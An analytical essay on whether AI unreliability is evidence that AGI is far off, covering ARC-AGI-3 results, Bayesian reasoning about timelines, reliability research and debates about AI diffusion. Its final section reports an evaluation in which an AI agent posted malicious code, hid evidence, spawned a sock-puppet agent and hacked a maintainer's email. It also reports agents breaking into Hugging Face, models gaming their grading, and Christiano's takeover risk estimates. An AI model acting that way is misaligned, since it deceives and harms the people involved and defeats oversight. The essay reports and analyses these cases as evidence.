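Some of the early failure on ARC-AGI-3 came from the way the foundation ran the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, did badly at two-dimensional puzzle games. Two settings tripled its score. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed long histories so that they still fit. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six with these settings. This counts against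 Kannegieter's claim that better surroundings can't make up for a lack of intelligence, since the model itself hadn't changed. But scores under the standard software also rose from below 1 percent to 81 percent, so the models must have improved greatly as well.

Kannegieter had also doubted that language models form any inner picture of the world. One research team claimed to have found one because a model's data placed cities roughly where they belong on a map. He pointed out that mere correlation would produce the same result, since texts mention Dallas with Houston far more often than with Hamburg. That was a good objection to the map experiment, but it doesn't apply to the ARC result, because Astra was playing games it hadn't seen. ARC Prize found that it wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play.

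The arithmetic limit has become mostly irrelevant. Kannegieter apparently had multiplication in mind, and the 10 percent figure is for GPT-4 working without tools. A model that can run code multiplies two five-digit numbers exactly. Whether the network has learned the rule for multiplication is scientifically interesting, but the answer would hardly change what an agent can do.

The "A is B" failure concerns facts that a model memorized in training. A model may correctly name an actor's mother but fail to name the actor when asked who her son is. If the prompt includes a document that states the fact, the model can usually answer in either direction. The failure may be a lasting quirk of how such networks store facts, which would make it the most structural of the three limits, but a system that looks facts up can get around it.

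Hallucination is the most persistent failure on Kannegieter's list, although wrong answers from the best-informed models fell by about two thirds in 2026. The flat claim that LLMs can't reason has held up worst. Faisal mentions that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Kannegieter's forecast could still come true, because AGI may not arrive by the end of 2027, but his reasons for it mostly stopped holding within two and a half years.

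The ARC scores may also overstate progress. The foundation designs each test around what current models can't do, so the first scores are low by design, and developers then work hard on that particular test. A rise from 1 to 81 percent in nine months therefore doesn't mean that general ability grew at that pace. No competition entry has yet won the grand prize for ARC-AGI-3, and the foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027 that will test the ability to invent new ideas. Models will probably do badly on it at first, so how long they take to improve will be more informative than their initial scores.

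### How much a failure should move a forecast

Whether a failure is evidence about timelines depends on how surprising it would be if AGI were close, compared with how surprising it would be if AGI were far off. Bayes' rule in the form of odds makes this exact. Let "early" mean that AGI arrives by some date, say 2030, and "late" that it arrives afterward or never. Then for any evidence E,

odds of early after E = odds of early before E × P(E | early) / P(E | late)

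The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the evidence is equally probable whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the forecast shouldn't change, however alarming the evidence is for other reasons.

Suppose someone starts with odds of 1:3, or a 25 percent chance, that AGI arrives early. This number and the ratios that follow are illustrative, not measured. The first piece of evidence is that AI systems in 2026 make mistakes a careful person wouldn't. Even if AGI arrives in 2029, the systems of 2026 would still be worse than people at many things, since otherwise AGI would already be here. The mistakes are therefore nearly as probable if AGI arrives early as if it arrives late, and a ratio of 0.9 seems about right. The odds become 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, and the chance of early arrival falls from 25 percent to 0.3/1.3, or about 23 percent.

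Failures that persist through years of heavy investment are evidence that AGI is not close. If it were close, most of them should have been fixed by now, while many would remain if it were far off. With a likelihood ratio of 1/3, the odds that AGI is close fall from 1:3 to 1:9, which is a 10 percent chance. The table adds two more cases.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance of early arrival, starting from 25% |
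|---|---|---|
| Current systems make errors | 0.9 | 23% |
| The same failures persist through years of heavy investment | 1/3 | 10% |
| Error rates fall steeply over those years | 2 | 40% |
| A convincing argument that current methods can't produce AGI | 1/100 | 0.3% |

A skeptic can combine many weak pieces of evidence into a strong case only if they are independent given the hypothesis. Ten independent failures with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 each would together lower a probability of 25 percent to about 10 percent, the same as one persistent failure. But if a model miscounts letters, garbles sums and loses track of a long argument all because it answers without working through the steps, those failures have one cause and should count roughly as one. A single improvement can then fix all three, as training models to reason in steps partly did.

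Selection bias weakens the case further. People who look for failures will find some as long as any exist, and some would exist in 2026 whether AGI is near or distant. A collection of embarrassing chatbot answers is therefore weak evidence about timelines, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The evidence is stronger when someone names a failure in advance, as Kannegieter did, and then checks whether it persists.

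Anyone who accepts this reasoning also has to apply it when AI overcomes a limit. The first ARC test dates from 2019, and in July 2024 models still scored about half as well as people. A skeptic who counted that as a persistent failure and moved from 25 to 10 percent ought to have reversed most of that change by the spring of 2026. Kannegieter complains that enthusiasts forget the limits deep learning hasn't overcome, but skeptics can just as easily drop a limit from their list once it is overcome and add a new one.

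### Level, trend and proof

Arguments about AGI often start from AI's current error rate. That rate is weaker evidence about timelines than its trend, or than a proof that no amount of work could bring it below some floor. Horowitz and Kahn at least pointed to a trend when they compared 2025 with 2022.

The best evidence of a bad trend comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Two years of new releases had greatly improved accuracy but had brought only small gains in reliability. Models from all the leading developers had similar reliability, which suggests that the whole industry has the problem. The paper's overall reliability score averages consistency (whether repeated runs go the same way), robustness (whether performance holds up when a request is reworded or a tool fails), and predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence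 matches its results). It scores the severity of harmful actions separately, because an average would hide rare disasters.

This is a serious finding for anyone thinking of deploying an agent. Its bearing on timelines is less clear, because of how the researchers define one of the measures. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that always fails scores 1 on this measure, the same as an agent that always succeeds. An agent that succeeds 10 percent of the time scores 0.64, as does one that succeeds 90 percent of the time, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0, the lowest possible score. A model could therefore go from failing nine times in ten to failing once in ten and end with the same score. The measure is designed this way to keep reliability separate from accuracy, but it means that a flat score over time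 doesn't show that the number of failures has stayed flat. Not every measure has this quirk, so it probably doesn't explain the whole plateau.

The models in that study are also from before the spring of 2026. Hallucination has fallen and models are wrong less often, but it is uncertain whether they have become much steadier or better at predicting their own failures. Someone who cares mostly about what AI can do at all should put the likelihood ratio for these trends above 1, while someone who thinks AGI must include steadiness might put it slightly below 1.

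A proof would matter more than either, but only if it showed that models can't become AGI. Pichai's remark is an opinion. The theorem by Kalai and colleagues applies to models that have completed only the first stage of training. Hunter and Bowen's claim of impossibility would be decisive if it were true, but it rests on how models learn, not on what trained models can do. Any proof that errors are unavoidable also needs the premise that an AGI can't make those errors. People invent memories and make arithmetic mistakes, yet they set the standard for general intelligence. A theorem that every language model sometimes hallucinates would be equally true whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2079, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Skeptics would need a proof that error rates can't fall low enough for the work AGI has to do, and nobody has produced one.

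### How unreliability could delay AGI

One good reason to think that unreliability and timelines are still connected is the lack of a theory of generalization, which Carchidi stresses. Without one, a forecaster who extends a line on a chart can't explain why the line should continue. This weakens the case for short timelines, but it weakens the case for long ones equally, because nobody can say where the line should stop either. Forecasters should therefore spread their probability over more years, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2030 for people who were nearly sure of it and raises it for people who had ruled it out.

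Another reason is that the remaining errors may be the hardest. Developers fix common failures first, which leaves what Kannegieter calls "the long tail of exceptions". Self-driving cars are the usual example, since decades passed between good demonstrations and service on public roads. If a system errs 10 percent of the time and developers halve the error rate every year, after 13 years it errs about 0.001 percent of the time, roughly Martell's "five nines". If the first halving takes a year and each later one takes 20 percent longer than the one before, the same improvement takes about 48 years.

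The length of that delay depends on how reliable the system must be. Four halvings would cut the error rate from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent, and with the slowdown they would take a little over five years instead of four. A system that matches people at most cognitive work probably needs only those four, because people aren't right 99.999 percent of the time. A system that fires weapons without a human check may need closer to thirteen. The long tail is therefore a much stronger argument for a delay in autonomous weapons than for a delay in AGI.

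The most important connection runs through AI research itself. Many short forecasts, Aschenbrenner's included, assume that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI. If agents did a share f of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the laboratory could go at most

1 / (1 − f)

times as fast as before. If the 46 percent success rate that OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks applied to all of a laboratory's work, the limit would be a speedup of 1.9. At 90 percent it would be 10, and at 99 percent it would be 100. On this simple model, agents that do half the work make research a good deal faster, but only very dependable ones could set off the runaway improvement that the shortest timelines rely on.

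Kannegieter's picture of a research bot overwhelmed by its own fabrications exaggerates the problem, because experiments often expose false claims and researchers can check results before building on them. The formula is also a bit too strict. A laboratory can shift its effort toward the kinds of work that agents do well, and it can run an unreliable agent ten times if someone can easily pick out the attempt that worked. The basic point still holds, though. If agents failed to become more dependable at research, that would be real evidence that AGI will arrive later, and skeptics should look for evidence there. Time horizons and the number of doublings between 50 percent and 99 percent success are attempts to measure how far agents are from being dependable.

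### Strategic effects before general ability

Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, thinks it is a mistake to focus on waiting for AGI. In a July 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he describes AI as "spiky", meaning that it advances quickly at some tasks and slowly at others. He is skeptical of the concept of AGI and doesn't expect it to sweep everything away like the coming of a Messiah. But he compares the change he expects from AI to the shift from feudalism to capitalism, and thinks it may take less than a decade.

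Danzig's main example is software, which AI can help people attack and defend. A country that gets this capability first can repair its own systems before anyone attacks them, or plant hidden access in an opponent's. He calls this advantage significant but perishable. Unreliability doesn't hinder an attacker much here. Suppose an AI system examines 10,000 programs and finds a usable flaw in only one of every fifty. It has still found 200 flaws, and its owner can confirm each one by trying it on a copy of the program. Dismissing the system because it fails 98 percent of the time would therefore be a serious misjudgment.

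Danzig recalls a similar mistake from the 1990s, when he was pushing the military to vaccinate some troops against anthrax. Some members of the Joint Staff wanted to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat, but the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg told them that such a vaccine was a fantasy. A military can wait for perfectly reliable AI in the same way, and it can also put off hard changes in the belief that AGI will solve everything later. ChinaTalk's co-host Teddy Collins, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said he most often met a third attitude, in which officials agreed that AI would be a very big deal and then proposed using it to speed up one existing process by 30 percent.

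None of this bears directly on when AGI will arrive, and a skeptic could accept all of it. Danzig himself doubts AGI, but he undermines the inference that we have time because AGI is far off.

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, disputes a different step in the skeptics' argument. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) extrapolates from current AI, which solves hard problems but fails at basic ones, and concludes that a military AGI might well have blind spots that enemies could exploit. It could outperform people on average and still fail in ways nobody expected. If that is right, a system could be brittle and still be AGI, so brittleness in today's systems is only weak evidence that AGI is far off.

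Weisiger isn't alarmed by this, because he thinks war would limit even a perfect intelligence. A competent opponent is unpredictable, and breaking through a well-prepared defense means heavy losses. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come, and the attackers could have lost everything if the French had understood the plan sooner. He writes that an AGI might have found the best plan available, but it would still have been a gamble. Skeptics can therefore doubt that AGI would transform war without claiming that AGI is decades away.

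### Invention and diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a careful account of where poor reliability slows AI's progress. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they distinguish three stages that move on different timescales: inventing new methods such as LLMs, developing products that use them, and adoption. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society, as electricity did, because each stage has its own speed limits.

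Slides by Narayanan list the gap between capability and reliability among those limits, along with the "last mile problem" of turning something that mostly works into a product. On this account, unreliability mainly delays the use of AI. A laboratory could invent a system that matches people at most cognitive work, and hospitals and airlines could still refuse it for years, perhaps rightly.

Readers easily mistake the three-stage argument for a claim about when AGI will be invented. A review in Jotwell, for example, presents it as a point about "the timeline for AGI". Slow adoption alone can't establish that date, for the same reason that Horowitz and Kahn's electricity example couldn't. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea of a sudden takeoff and regard superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, as incoherent, but those views about the technology need their own arguments.

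Diffusion could still affect invention. Narayanan's slides state that learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing. If so, an unreliable system gets less use, developers collect less experience from it, and the next system improves more slowly. Unreliability could plausibly delay AGI this way, and the effect would matter most in fields where practice can't take place inside a computer.

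Carchidi repeats Narayanan and Kapoor's observation that new technology spreads slowly where failures are dangerous, but the American military doesn't fit this pattern very well. The Pentagon adopted generative AI quickly and used AI to help choose targets in a war, despite gaps in its oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that most of this use is low-stakes office work, but the targeting is harder to reconcile with their view. Fear of a rival can evidently push an institution to adopt AI before it is reliable, so unreliability slows adoption only where someone with authority insists on reliability.

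*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply critical of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that capability runs ahead of reliability and that safety-critical fields adopt new technology slowly. It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to understate AI's impact. This seems a fair warning about how readers use the essay, but a less fair criticism of the essay itself, which compares AI to a technology as consequential as electricity.

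### Systems that are capable and can't be trusted

So far "unreliable" has mostly meant that a system tries to do a job and fails. A system can also be untrustworthy because it competently does something else. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, recounts a case that Paul Christiano described from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent had posted malicious code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to complete a challenge. When the project's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and hacked the maintainer's email.

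A commander should trust that agent less than one that hallucinates a part number. But the incident doesn't suggest weak ability, because a much weaker system couldn't have carried out the deception. Such failures are more likely if very capable systems are close than if they are far away, so their likelihood ratio for early arrival is above 1. With an illustrative ratio of 1.5, the 25 percent chance of early arrival would rise to 33 percent. OpenAI's agents also combined skill and bad conduct when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. If a skeptic includes such incidents in a general list of AI failures and cites the list as evidence for long timelines, that part of the list supports shorter timelines instead.

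Christiano himself draws the opposite conclusion from Kannegieter's. He helped invent the standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, led AI safety at the U.S. government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control and a president who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the U.S. military. Christiano puts the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He admits that the risk is hard to estimate, and he hopes that governments will slow development.

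His worry starts with models being untrustworthy. Training rewards models for high scores rather than for wanting to help, and they are learning to game the grading. Greater ability doesn't fix this and may make the gaming harder to catch. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview that month with Patel (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if laboratories don't slow down. He also put the risk of a takeover within the year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, an estimate that, unlike the first, allows for the possibility of a slowdown. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

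These are one expert's judgments, and he doesn't derive them from a measurement that others could repeat. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, gives them considerable weight because of Christiano's experience, but notes that Christiano himself stresses how uncertain the timing is. Experts with similar experience disagree with Christiano by decades. Anyone who thinks one in three is far too high has to argue with him about how fast capability is growing. Pointing out that nobody can trust the systems doesn't rebut him, because his argument starts from that premise.
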